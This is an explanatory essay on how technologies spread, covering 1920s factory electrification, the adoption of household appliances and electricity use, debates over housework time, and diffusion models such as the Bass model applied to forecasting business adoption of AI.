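David and Wright attribute the 1920s productivity surge only partly to electricity, because labour also became more expensive. More than a million Europeans a year, on average, had arrived in the United States before 1914, until the war blocked immigration and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 closed it off. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced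 each other, since an electrified plant was easier to disrupt and so benefited more from reliable, experienced workers. Firms were also copying Henry Ford's assembly methods, which suited electric power but were a separate innovation.

According to Damron's summary, growth-accounting studies, which divide growth among its sources, attribute to electrification between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth from 1919 to 1929. That growth was 5% a year, so even a quarter of it would be more than the sector's entire annual growth in the decades before. The estimates leave at least half of the growth to other causes.

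Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, are more sceptical. They re-estimated American productivity growth for 1899 to 1941 using a better measure of workers' education. This attributed more of the growth to better-educated labour, so their estimate of total factor productivity growth across the private economy was 1.3% a year, compared with 1.7% in the standard estimates. They also tested whether electricity had large spillovers, meaning productivity gains beyond the direct return on the equipment. For manufacturing, they related the acceleration in each industry's productivity to the growth in its electric motor capacity per hour of labour.

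They reject the claim that such spillovers drove American productivity growth, and instead credit an economy that was good at letting new firms and methods replace old ones. But they confirm that manufacturing was unusual in the 1920s, when it produced only about a quarter of the economy's output but about three quarters of its productivity growth. Their argument mainly weakens the claim that electricity drove growth across the whole economy, and has less bearing on the claim that it changed factories.

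Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, question whether there was a delay. They studied manufacturing in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. Industries that already used a lot of power in 1890 had the most use for electricity, and counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant could buy it cheaply. If electricity raised productivity quickly, these industries should have pulled ahead of other industries by more in those counties than elsewhere.

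An industry at the 75th percentile of power use gained about 4% in labour productivity by 1900 relative to one at the 25th, and about 11% by 1920. The gap then stayed roughly constant until 1940. When the researchers ignored location and compared industries across the country, the gains appeared only in 1930, matching the long lag found in earlier work. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that factories could reorganise fairly quickly once they had it. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, industries near hydropower that used a lot of power had more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations.

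This is strong evidence against the idea that factories needed forty years to work out how to use electric motors. But it doesn't explain the surge of the 1920s, because the advantage of being near hydropower stopped growing in 1920, just as the national surge began. The method also cannot measure a general improvement in factory design, because it removes any gain that all counties or all industries shared. And the gap took twenty years to grow from 4% to 11%, which is fast only compared with the older account.

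Damron's mills provide the most direct test, because he could compare the same mill before and after it switched. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%, compared with mills that did not switch. The electrified mills installed more power and more spindles per worker, but the extra equipment explains little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. The most likely remaining explanation is that they rearranged their machines, although Damron could not observe this directly. Among 1,140 plants in other industries that he could trace between reports, output per worker rose by about a quarter.

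By a rough calculation from these estimates, the switch from steam to motors can account for only about a tenth of the surge. Motors' share of horsepower rose by about 27 percentage points in the 1920s. If that meant another 27% of manufacturing converted to electricity, and each conversion raised output per worker by a quarter, the national average would have risen by about 7%. Output per hour rose by 72%. The rest must have come from new factories, from plants that already had motors and learned to use them better, or from causes unrelated to electricity. The first two would fit David's argument well, but the surviving statistics can't separate them from the third.

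### What a motor counted for

The main obstacle is that the horsepower series records only what kind of machine supplied the power. A motor turning forty-year-old shafts counted the same as motors of equal total horsepower mounted on machines in a rebuilt factory. In Damron's data, about 29% of electrified mills used electricity alongside steam or water. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10% more per worker than mills without electricity, while partly electrified mills produced about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These are comparisons between separate mills, so better management may explain part of the 10% gap. A survey that asked these mills whether they used electricity would have counted both the fully and the partly electrified ones as adopters.

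The series can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose ten identical workshops each have a 100-horsepower steam engine. If one of them replaces its engine with a 100-horsepower motor on the old shafts, motors' share of horsepower goes from zero to 10%, and nothing else changes on the workshop floor. If that workshop instead puts a motor on every machine, it might need 600 horsepower of motors. Motors would then account for 600 of the 1,500 total horsepower, or 40%, although nine of the ten workshops still run on steam. Some of the rise in the national series in the 1920s therefore probably came from existing users installing more motors.

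Because of that quirk, the records give a faint indication of how deeply factories had adopted electricity. Between 1899 and 1919, motors went from 5% to more than half of the power capacity for driving machines, while that total capacity grew slightly more slowly than the capital invested in factories. Between 1919 and 1929, total capacity grew by 47% and capital by 8%. Devine attributes much of the change to unit drive, which needed more motors. Motor capacity kept growing after motors' share of machine drive had begun to flatten. From 1929 to 1939 the share rose only from 78% to 86%, but factories added about a third to their motor capacity, even during the Depression.

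## What happened in homes after they were wired?

Breadth and depth of adoption are easier to tell apart in the electrical records of American homes than in those of factories, because utilities metered each home's use. The share of homes with electric service, the share that owned each appliance and the average home's electricity consumption all followed separate curves. Nearly every home had service by the 1950s, the decade when consumption per home grew fastest.

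### Getting connected

Edison's company opened its first central power station in New York in 1882 with 59 customers, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. In 1907 about 8% of American dwellings used electricity. Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide, puts the share at 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1929. The Depression then stalled the rise, and the 1940 census found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes.

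Tobey's history of household electrification, *Technology as Freedom* (1997), counts appliances both per hundred homes and per hundred electrified homes. Dividing the first count by the second implies that 96% of homes had electricity in 1950 and practically all did in 1960. It gives 74% for 1929, so the figures for the 1920s are only accurate to within several points.

Farms were the last to get electricity. Only 2% had it in 1920 and 9% in 1929, because a line to a few scattered farms cost a utility far more per customer than a line down a city street. From 1936, the federal Rural Electrification Administration lent money to cooperatives that built their own lines, and almost 80% of farms had service by 1950. The last stage of adoption therefore depended more on supply than on demand, much as it had for factories far from a hydroelectric plant.

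Early wiring often fed only fixed lamps in the walls and ceilings, because most houses lacked suitable circuits and outlets, according to the Oregon History Project's *Woman Irons in Electrified Kitchen, c. 1940*. Tobey's estimates imply that about 44% of electrified homes had wiring that could carry a refrigerator in 1929, and about 70% in 1940. These figures are rough, since he inferred the number of homes with modern wiring from how many had electric ranges. But they suggest that most electrified homes in 1929 would have needed electrical work before they could run a refrigerator.

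For households, new circuits were a complementary investment, and rural cooperatives promoted them along with the connection itself. *Meet Mr. Kilowatt*, published in Technology's Stories, describes a travelling farm equipment show in December 1939 where federal officials explained how to finance home wiring and electrical equipment.

### One appliance at a time

Tobey's counts show how differently the appliances spread. The figures are the number of each appliance per hundred electrified homes.

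| Appliance | 1922 | 1929 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatiron | 60 | 81 | 82 | 81 | 85 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 30 | 39 | 50 | 54 | 69 |
| Clothes washer | 23 | 27 | 42 | 50 | 73 |
| Refrigerator | 0.1 | 6 | 49 | 70 | 94 |
| Range | 1 | 3 | 8 | 17 | 31 |

The electric iron replaced a heavy iron that women had to keep reheating on the stove, and families bought one soon after they got electricity. The share of wired homes with an electric iron had leveled off by 1929 and barely changed over the next twenty years, even as millions more homes were connected. The electric range needed heavier wiring and had to compete with stoves that already worked, and fewer than a third of homes had one in 1960.

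Trade figures are higher for some appliances. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2001) cites a trade journal that reported irons in 71% of wired homes and washing machines in 36% in 1926. *Electricity In Your Home*, a newspaper item with figures to the end of 1931, gives 40.8% for washing machines, 45.5% for vacuum cleaners and 5.3% for ranges. Tobey's figures for washing machines are lower, at 27 per hundred electrified homes in 1929 and 37 in 1933. The trade may have counted machines sold without fully subtracting those that wore out. The sources agree on the order, with irons far ahead and ranges far behind.

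Tobey argues from his figures that the 1920s brought no appliance revolution. In 1929 fewer than one home in four owned more than two electric appliances, and those homes were mostly well off. He attributes the later spread of appliances to the New Deal, especially its housing programmes, while other historians attribute it to private salesmanship and consumer choice. The timing fits his explanation, since the number of refrigerators per hundred electrified homes rose eightfold between 1929 and 1940. But the price of electricity was also falling in those years, and ownership counts are not enough to separate the two causes.

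### Why radios outsold washing machines

Between 1929 and 1933, in the worst of the Depression, the number of radios per hundred American homes rose from 33 to 72, while the number of washing machines rose from 20 to 24.

Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, find that entertainment appliances generally spread faster than housework appliances in the United States and Britain from the 1920s on. One reason they give is that the whole family wanted a radio or television, whereas housework appliances were for women. Entertainment goods also improved quickly, and the cost of the stimulation they provided kept falling. People wanted that stimulation badly enough to put it first in the appliance budget.

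Canadian ownership figures for 1957, which Greenwood and colleagues reproduce, fit this account. Among families earning $2,000 to $2,999 a year, 83% had a television, close to the 91% among families earning $6,000 to $7,999. Only 40% of the poorer group had a vacuum cleaner, a much older product, compared with 83% of the richer group.

Washing machines were hard to sell, as Scott (2020) shows from company archives in *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*. Many white-collar families already sent their washing to a commercial laundry or paid a laundress, and in the South even most working-class white families did. For them, buying a machine meant bringing an unpleasant chore back into the house. One trade journal conceded that the washer had "no luxury appeal, and no entertainment value". Manufacturers therefore relied on door-to-door salesmen.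 Easy, a large manufacturer, estimated that house-to-house selling made up 70 to 75% of its sales in 1927. Its rival Maytag had about 6,800 door-to-door salesmen, who would demonstrate the machine by doing a family's wash in their kitchen. Maytag expected one sale for every six demonstrations.

The refrigerator does not fit a simple split between entertainment and housework. It was newer and more expensive than the washer, but more homes had one by 1940. Scott attributes this to the refrigerator doing what the icebox had done, so families did not have to change their habits. How much a family had to change to use an appliance may have mattered as much as whether the appliance was fun.

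### Income and price

Richer families bought appliances first, and poorer ones followed as prices fell. Greenwood and colleagues model this decision. In their model, a family can run its home the old way, which costs nothing to set up but takes many hours, or buy a set of appliances that takes fewer hours and does more. The set costs every family the same, so a family earning half the average wage gives up twice as many hours' pay for it as one earning the average wage, and waits longer for the price to fall. In each period, a family buys if its expected lifetime wellbeing is higher with the purchase than without it.

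By 1965, according to one survey, ownership of the basic appliances no longer depended much on income. Families in every income group had refrigerators and irons. Among families in which the wife had a job, 78% of those earning $3,000 to $4,999 owned a washing machine, as did 92% of those earning $8,000 or more. But only 17% of the poorer group had an automatic washer, compared with 63% of the richer group. With the older kind, somebody had to stand by and feed each item through a wringer. A count of washing machines would have made the two groups look similar, although the machines did much less of the work in the poorer homes.

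The price of power mattered too. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), enough to run a 100-watt lamp for ten hours, cost a household an average of 8.5 cents in 1914, 5.8 cents in 1931 and 3 cents in 1949. In the Tennessee Valley, where a federal agency supplied the power, it cost only about 1.5 cents in 1949. The average home there used roughly 2,760 kWh, 70% more than the national average of about 1,625. Cheap power was surely part of the reason, though homes in the valley may also have had less access to piped gas.

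### How much electricity each home used

American homes used 3.2 billion kWh in 1920, 72 billion in 1950 and 196 billion in 1960, according to the Census Bureau's historical series. The growth came from both new connections and higher use per home.

To separate the two, the table divides total residential use by the number of homes with electricity. The averages for 1921 and 1931 come from *Electricity In Your Home*. For later years, the number of electrified homes is the household count in Brower, Ruggles and Sutch's *Households, by farm-nonfarm residence* multiplied by the share of homes with service.

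| Year | Residential use (billion kWh) | Homes with electricity (millions) | Use per home (kWh) | Yearly growth in use per home since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 3.5 | 10.2 | 347 | |
| 1931 | 11.7 | 20.3 | 570 | 5% |
| 1940 | 24.1 | 27.5 | 875 | 5% |
| 1950 | 72.2 | 41.7 | 1,730 | 7% |
| 1960 | 196.3 | 52.6 | 3,730 | 8% |
| 1970 | 453.0 | 62.9 | 7,200 | 7% |

These are estimates. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2016), for example, has a higher total for 1960, which would raise that year's average by about 3%.

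In the 1920s, household electricity use grew more from new customers than from greater use per home. The number of electrified homes doubled, while use per home rose by about two thirds. From 1921 to 1950 the two contributed about equally, as the number of homes quadrupled and use per home quintupled. Between 1950 and 1970, most of the growth came from use per home, which more than quadrupled. The number of homes rose by half, mostly because there were more households. If the homes of 1970 had each used only as much as the average electrified home of 1921, they would have consumed about 22 billion kWh, a twentieth of the actual figure.

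Household electricity use still had decades of growth ahead in 1929, even though four in five electrified homes already had an iron, the most popular appliance. *Electricity In Your Home*, an anonymous item that reads like utility publicity, predicted that average use would rise at an accelerating rate because families had barely begun to buy the larger appliances. That prediction was right for the next three decades. Ownership of each appliance had its own limit, but new appliances kept arriving before the old ones had stopped spreading.

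### Where use per home levelled off

The rapid growth in home electricity use eventually ended. On the lines of rural cooperatives, average use per home rose by more than 7% a year from 1948 to 1978, but by less than 1% a year from then until 2013, according to Carolina Country's *Annual residential electricity consumption 1948–2013*. At those rates, use grew more than sevenfold in the first period and by no more than about 40% in the second.

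Growth in household electricity use slowed similarly at the national level. Design News' *Here's How Energy Consumption Has Changed* (2019) gives an average of 10,972 kWh per residential customer in 2018, which works out to less than 1% growth a year since 1970.

Part of the explanation is price, since electricity had become cheaper for decades and then became more expensive in the 1970s. Carolina Country also points to efficiency, because families kept adding devices but replaced old appliances with ones that used less power. EPRINC's *U.S. Electricity Production and Prices* likewise cites efficiency to explain why the country's total electricity output grew by only 0.5% a year from 2003 to 2023.

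The flattening in kilowatt-hours overstates how far depth had levelled off. A new refrigerator that keeps food as cold as the old one on half the power lowers the household's measured use, even though it does the same work. Morrison's *Ninety Years of U.S. Household Energy History* instead measures electricity's share of all the energy that households used directly, including gas, oil, coal and wood. That share was 4% in 1950, 9% in 1960 and 31% in 1990, and about half of the rise to 1990 came after 1970. By that measure, electricity was still taking over work from other fuels after growth in consumption per home had slowed.

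### Did the machines cut housework?

Electric appliances could save a great deal of time on a single job. In 1945–46 the Rural Electrification Administration supervised a study of 12 farm wives and reported on one of them, a Mrs Verett, in detail. Without electricity, she took about four hours to wash 38 pounds of laundry and another four and a half to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, the washing took 41 minutes and the ironing an hour and three quarters. Her total fell from eight and a half hours to under two and a half. Her old method already included a gas-powered washer, and the new one came with running hot water, so the comparison is not strictly between hand and machine.

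Greenwood and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the time saved by electric appliances reduced weekly housework. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that the average household spent 58 hours a week on meals, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975. The sociologist Joann Vanek, using time diaries, found hardly any change over several decades. In 1965–66, mothers with jobs did about 26 hours of housework a week and mothers without jobs about 55, about the same as in earlier decades.

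Greenwood and colleagues point out that the average could fall even if Vanek was right, because more women took jobs and so moved from the 55-hour group to the 26-hour group. This cannot fully reconcile the two sets of numbers, because even if every mother had taken a job, the average would have fallen only to 26 hours, well above Lebergott's 18. The rest of the gap must come from a real fall after 1966 or from differences in what Vanek and Lebergott counted. Some evidence supports a later fall. In a survey that Greenwood and colleagues cite, working wives' housework fell from 20.2 hours a week in 1976 to 15.9 in 1988, while that of wives without jobs fell only from 34.0 to 32.2.

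Their own model cannot settle the matter, because it assumes that appliances reduce housework and asks what would follow for women's employment.

If Vanek was right, something else took up the hours that were saved. One explanation is that standards rose and families washed more often. Mrs Verett would have had to do about three and a half times as much laundry to use up her entire saving. Another is that housewives took over work they had paid others to do. A woman who bought a machine and stopped sending her washing out did more laundry herself. Households also employed fewer paid domestic workers over the same period, so total labour per shirt may have fallen a good deal while the housewife's week stayed the same length. Finally, Scott finds that the early machines removed most of the drudgery but a much smaller share of the time.

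Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, objects that the other researchers didn't know which households owned which appliances. They compared early years with later ones and assumed that the later homes had more machines. A 1997 Australian survey recorded both the appliances in each home and how people spent their time. Owning an appliance was rarely associated with less unpaid work for women, and was sometimes associated with more. This evidence is more direct than the others had, but large families have more washing and more reason to buy a dryer, so the owners might have done even more housework without one.

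Bowden and Offer suggest that what else people could do with their time mattered as much as the housework appliances. In their account, these appliances did not shorten the domestic working day until television arrived and took up a large part of it. People then watched more and more, until another hour of viewing was no more satisfying than an hour of housework.

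## What can models of product diffusion predict?

By 1929, ownership of electric irons had levelled off and ownership of refrigerators had barely begun to rise, but nobody could have been sure of either at the time. Economists and marketing researchers use equations called diffusion models to forecast, from a product's first years, how many people will eventually adopt it and when. The main models are based on different explanations of why people adopt at different times, but they all produce very similar S-curves.

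### Three reasons for an S-curve

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the spread of hybrid seed in each state and district, but gave no reason why the curve should be logistic. Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial innovations in the 1960s, supplied one. As David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, reconstructs the argument, firms learn about an innovation from firms that already use it, much as people catch a disease. Let $F$ be the share of firms that have adopted. If firms meet at random, the chance that a user meets a non-user is proportional to $F(1-F)$. Some of those non-users then adopt, so

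$$\frac{dF}{dt} = bF(1-F)$$

where $b$ is the speed of imitation. Few firms adopt at first because there are few users to learn from, and few adopt at the end because almost nobody is left to persuade. The solution is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. For a lower ceiling $K$, the last term becomes $(1-F/K)$.

Mansfield applied the model to 12 innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Stokey's survey *Technology Diffusion* (2020) reports that the time for half of the larger firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster if they were more profitable, and more slowly if they cost a lot relative to a firm's assets.

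In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added a second influence. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the models descended from his, give the basic equation as

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1-F)$$

The first bracket is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. Its first part, $p$, is outside influence, such as advertising, news or a person's own taste for new things, and it stays the same however many others have adopted. The second part is imitation, $q$, which Bass multiplied by the share of people who already have the product. If $p$ is zero, the equation becomes the logistic one. If $q$ is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. Starting from no adopters, the solution is

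$$F(t) = \frac{p\left(1-e^{-(p+q)t}\right)}{p+q\,e^{-(p+q)t}}$$

Multiplying $F(t)$ by $m$, the number of people who will ever adopt, gives the number of adopters at time $t$.

David rejected the idea that late adopters are simply uninformed. In his threshold models, everyone knows about the innovation and wants to maximise profit, and those who wait are right to wait, because it does not yet pay for them. He faulted Griliches for ignoring fixed costs, which can make an innovation worth buying only for larger users. Stephen Davies later built a similar model for firms of different sizes. Suppose a system costs $c(t)$ to install, a cost that falls over time, and saves $v$ per employee over its life. A firm adopts once its number of employees reaches the threshold

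$$s^*(t) = \frac{c(t)}{v}$$

If the system costs \$50,000 and saves \$1,000 per employee, firms with at least 50 employees buy it. When the cost falls to \$25,000, firms with at least 25 employees buy it too.

Greenwood and colleagues' model of families buying appliances works the same way, with income in place of firm size. According to *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010), a falling price produces an S-curve even if families don't imitate each other, provided that incomes follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of income forms a bell curve.

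A good fit therefore cannot show which explanation is right, and the explanations lead to different forecasts. If firms hold back because they have not yet learned from other users, time alone will be enough for them to adopt. If they hold back because the benefit is smaller than the cost, they will adopt only when the technology gets cheaper or better. Peres and colleagues suggest that both mechanisms operate, one after the other. They cite a study of 31 successful American product categories, which found that sales of those launched after the Second World War took off after six years on average. Across the products, the price at takeoff had fallen to 63% of its original level, but only 1.7% of eventual buyers had bought. That is too few owners to have persuaded many others, so the early growth probably came from falling prices, with imitation taking over afterwards.

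The Census Bureau's figures on AI use by firm size only partly fit a simple fixed-cost threshold model. Large firms are well ahead, as the model predicts, but firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nine. This is not very surprising, because a chatbot subscription has almost no fixed cost. The threshold may matter more for the costly integration that most firms have not attempted.

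### A Bass forecast, step by step

The coefficients that forecasters most often quote as averages across past products are $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$ a year. With these values, the number of new adopters peaks after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q} = \frac{\ln(12.67)}{0.41} \approx 6.2 \text{ years}$$

By the peak, $(q-p)/2q$ of eventual adopters, or 46%, have the product. *The Bass Model of Diffusion* (Jeyaraj and Sabherwal, 2014) gives the height of the peak as $m(p+q)^2/4q$, or 11% of eventual adopters a year. Cumulative adoption reaches 15% of eventual adopters in year 3, 33% in year 5, 81% in year 10 and 97% in year 15. Imitation accounts for 85% of new adopters at the peak and about four fifths over the life of the product.

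The estimates behind these averages vary a lot. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications from only 15 articles, and some researchers had used the same data. A later review by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, which *Product Adoption and Diffusion* summarises, reports average values of $p$ from 0.0007 to 0.03. If $p$ is 0.0007 and $q$ stays at 0.38, the peak comes after 16.5 years instead of 6.2.

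In *The choice of Bass model coefficients to forecast diffusion for innovative products*, Massiani and Gohs set out to recommend coefficients for forecasting electric car sales in Germany but ended up warning against doing so. Published estimates for cars included $q = 0.09$ for first cars in Australia and $q = 0.709$ for hybrids in the United States. Their own estimates of $p$ depended heavily on how many cars they assumed people would eventually buy.

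Jeyaraj and Sabherwal also list the model's assumptions: each person either adopts the product or does not, its value never changes, nobody gives it up, and the number of potential adopters is fixed. These assumptions fit refrigerators reasonably well but fit AI badly, because AI systems improve every few months and a person who tries a chatbot once counts the same as one who uses it all day.

### Sales without new owners

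The basic Bass model covers only first purchases, but refrigerators wear out, and a manufacturer also sells replacements. If every unit lasts $L$ years and every owner replaces it, then

$$\text{sales}(t) = m\,[f(t) + f(t-L) + f(t-2L) + \dots]$$

where $f$ is the rate of first adoption, $dF/dt$. Suppose a product has the average coefficients, 100 eventual owners and a life of ten years. First purchases peak at 11 a year in year 6. In year 16, 98% of the eventual owners already have the product and first purchases have fallen below one a year. Yet sales reach nearly 12 a year, a new record, because everyone who bought at the peak is buying again.

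Rising sales are therefore poor evidence that a product is reaching new people or that its owners are using it more. AI subscriptions are an extreme case, since customers pay again every month.

Norton and Bass extended the Bass model in 1987 to products that come in generations, such as successive computer chips. In the version that Langrené and colleagues give, each generation's potential sales are the number of its eventual adopters multiplied by the average rate at which they buy. That buying rate is the closest thing to depth in the Bass family of models, but it is constant. The model can show customers moving from one generation to the next, and new generations bringing in new customers, but it can't show existing customers using a given generation more over time.

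### The ceiling problem

The hardest number to estimate is the ceiling. Griliches set his ceilings by hand and then rearranged the logistic equation into a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{F}{K-F} = a + bt$$

For a given ceiling $K$, two observations determine $a$ and $b$. So if the second observation is higher than the first, exactly one logistic curve passes through both for each ceiling above the second.

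The Census Bureau's survey of AI use, BTOS, shows how much this matters. Kent Applied lists 17.3% of firms using AI in the survey covering November 3 to 16, 2025, and 24.6% in the one covering September 21 to October 4, 2026. Both surveys came after the Bureau's first change of wording and before its second, so the figures are comparable. The table extends three curves that pass exactly through both figures.

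| Assumed ceiling | April 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of firms | 27% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of firms | 29% | 36% | 44% | 54% |
| 100% of firms | 29% | 38% | 50% | 73% |

Adoption is nearly flat by late 2027 with a 30% ceiling, but with a 100% ceiling it passes half of all firms in December 2028 and is still climbing two years later. In April 2027 the lowest and highest curves are only about 2.5 percentage points apart, a small gap for a survey whose result once fell 1.4 points in two weeks. The 60% and 100% curves are still only two points apart at the end of 2027.

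The 22 surveys between the two readings help a little in estimating the ceiling. Averaged in four blocks of six surveys, the share of firms using AI was 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%, so each rise was larger than the last. A logistic curve with a 30% ceiling grows fastest at 15%, so its growth should have been slowing throughout. That ceiling therefore looks too low, if adoption is logistic at all. But it is hard to tell a 60% ceiling from a 100% ceiling using these surveys, because growth should still be speeding up under both. The early part of any logistic curve is close to exponential, and the ceiling has almost no effect on it.

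Fitting the ceiling by computer does not solve the problem. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data, whatever that year was. They refitted the Bass model to 12 innovations as later observations came in. When the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% and the estimated $q$ fell by about 10%. Forecasters therefore tended to predict that growth would stop soon and to raise the ceiling when growth continued.

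This happened even in data that the researchers had simulated from the Bass model itself, so the model was not at fault. The data contained too little information to estimate that many coefficients reliably, and the problem was worse when the data were noisy, the series was short or adoption was far from its ceiling. In realistic conditions the method could put the ceiling 20% too low, $p$ 20% too low and $q$ 30% too high. In the worked example, errors of that size would put the peak only about four months early but leave out a fifth of eventual adopters. In six of the innovations, adding coefficients to make the model more realistic made the estimates shift more.

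Bemmaor and Lee (2002) replied in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* that ceiling estimates can drift the opposite way, depending on how lopsided the true curve is. A forecaster therefore cannot simply add 20% to the estimated ceiling. Bemmaor and Lee also used a more general model that includes Bass's as a special case, but its forecasts lost accuracy faster than Bass's as the horizon grew longer.

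A temporary slump in sales makes forecasting even harder. Peres and colleagues describe "saddles", in which sales peak, drop for a substantial time and then rise above the first peak. One cause is a weak link between early enthusiasts and the main market, so that the first group finishes buying before the second has begun. A small recession can also cause one. Massiani and Gohs cite a 2012 thesis that fitted a diffusion model to American sales of alternative-fuel vehicles, which had fallen after 2007, and concluded that sales had already peaked. Americans now buy far more hybrid and electric cars a year than they did in 2007.

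Forecasters can instead set the ceiling from other evidence. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, recommends surveying customers about their long-term intentions and using the sales data only to estimate $p$ and $q$. But people tend to overstate what they will buy. Griliches's study of hybrid corn suggests that the amount adopters stand to gain is better evidence. For AI, this would mean estimating how many firms could use it profitably, or for how many tasks. That estimate changes whenever the models improve.

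### Borrowing from other products

If a product's own history is too short to forecast from, the usual method, as Lilien and colleagues describe it, is to take $p$ and $q$ from a similar product that has already spread and combine them with a separate estimate of the new product's ceiling. Researchers have forecast hybrid car sales in Korea from sales in Japan, and electric car sales in Denmark from registrations in Norway. Massiani and Gohs object to the Danish forecast. They argue that if Norwegians have bought many more electric cars than Danes, demand in the two countries may well differ, and so may the coefficients.

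The method is also biased towards success. Firms and researchers keep records of products that sold, and little is known about the sales of products that failed, so nearly all the available comparisons lead to an optimistic forecast. Choosing a comparison takes judgment, and the choice can change the forecast a great deal. Mansfield's 12 innovations all came from four industries and eventually reached every firm he followed, but the slowest took 16 times as long as the fastest to reach half the firms.

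Comparing AI with electricity or the refrigerator is also forecasting by analogy. But the borrowed $p$ and $q$ describe only the breadth of adoption, which differs little between the two technologies because nearly every American home ended up with both.

Another approach is to forecast adoption from a product's characteristics. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2022 survey of 678 American adults about 65 consumer technologies, 25 of them with AI built in. Respondents said which technologies their household owned and rated those they recognised. A second survey in 2025 asked 683 people about ownership again. The main model used four of the ratings (usefulness, enjoyment, ease of use and whether other people approve) and the product's age. The researchers left out one technology at a time, fitted the model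 to the other 64 and predicted how many people owned the missing one.

Predictions from age alone missed by 14.4 percentage points on average. Adding people's ratings reduced the error to 12.0 points. With AI models' ratings of the same products, the error fell to 7.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 7.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Ease of use had the largest weight in all three versions. Randomly swapping the Claude ratings between products raised the error to about 14.8 points, so the ratings contained real information about the products.

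It is less clear what kind of information the ratings contain. The AI models rated the products in 2026, when it was public knowledge which ones had caught on, and this may have influenced the ratings. Vartanova and colleagues tested for this influence by comparing earlier and later versions of each AI model on newer products, and found no sign of it. But they could not run the test on the 65 main products, because every version's training data already included how those had turned out.

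The method did much worse at predicting change. Between 2022 and 2025, ownership of the average product moved by about three points. A forecast from the product's age and its 2022 ownership missed by 2.56 points, and adding the ratings left the error between 2.55 and 2.61. This was a weak test because ownership of most products barely changed. Still, the method has not yet been shown to predict growth, which a forecast of AI adoption must do.

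Vartanova and colleagues also left out habit, a standard predictor in studies of technology adoption, because habit reflects how much people use a technology rather than whether they have adopted it.

### Ceilings that rise, and crashes

Households' use of electricity kept growing because new appliances kept raising its limit. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, put that kind of growth into equations. Each technology in their model grows logistically towards its own ceiling:

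$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = r y_i\left(1-\frac{y_i}{u_i}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the level of technology $i$, which can mean its performance, output or demand, and $u_i$ is the ceiling on that level. Each of the ten technologies is linked in a network to about five of the others. A technology's ceiling rises when the technologies it is linked to are more developed than it is, and never falls. Growth can therefore flatten and then resume when a related invention creates new uses for an old one.

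The researchers then added supply, demand and investment to their model. In it, moderate investment produces steady growth, but too much investment, or too strong an influence between technologies, produces irregular booms and busts. They compare these with the speculative craze for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) around 2021, and argue that AI could suffer a similar bust, or "AI winter".

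The model shows that such crashes can happen, but it gives no date or probability for one. It uses the same growth rate for every technology in the network for simplicity, and it does not count adopters. For a forecaster, it is mainly useful for showing that a pause in growth can mean a temporary ceiling, an investment bust or true saturation, and that the three can look alike in a short series.

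### From owners to depth

The $F$ in the logistic equation does not have to be a share of people. Griliches used the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed, which combines breadth and depth. Mansfield counted firms, and used the share of large firms that had adopted a new method as a stand-in for the share of output made with it. Since then, most diffusion models have counted owners or first purchases. These models can help predict how many people will have a product, particularly if there is good outside evidence on the ceiling, but they are almost no help in predicting how much each owner will use it.

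To forecast depth, a model also needs a curve for what happens after adoption. Let $d(a)$ be the share of an adopter's work that the technology does after $a$ years of use. If adopters do equal amounts of work, the share of everybody's work that the technology does at time $t$ is

$$U(t) = \int_0^t f(s)\,d(t-s)\,ds$$

This adds up the people who adopted at each earlier time $s$, weighted by how deeply they use the technology now. An invented example uses the average Bass coefficients and assumes that everyone eventually adopts, and that each adopter's depth rises evenly from zero to 50% over ten years and then stays there.

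| Years since launch | Breadth | Share of all work the technology does |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 46% | 6% |
| 10 | 81% | 18% |
| 15 | 97% | 38% |
| 20 | more than 99% | 48% |

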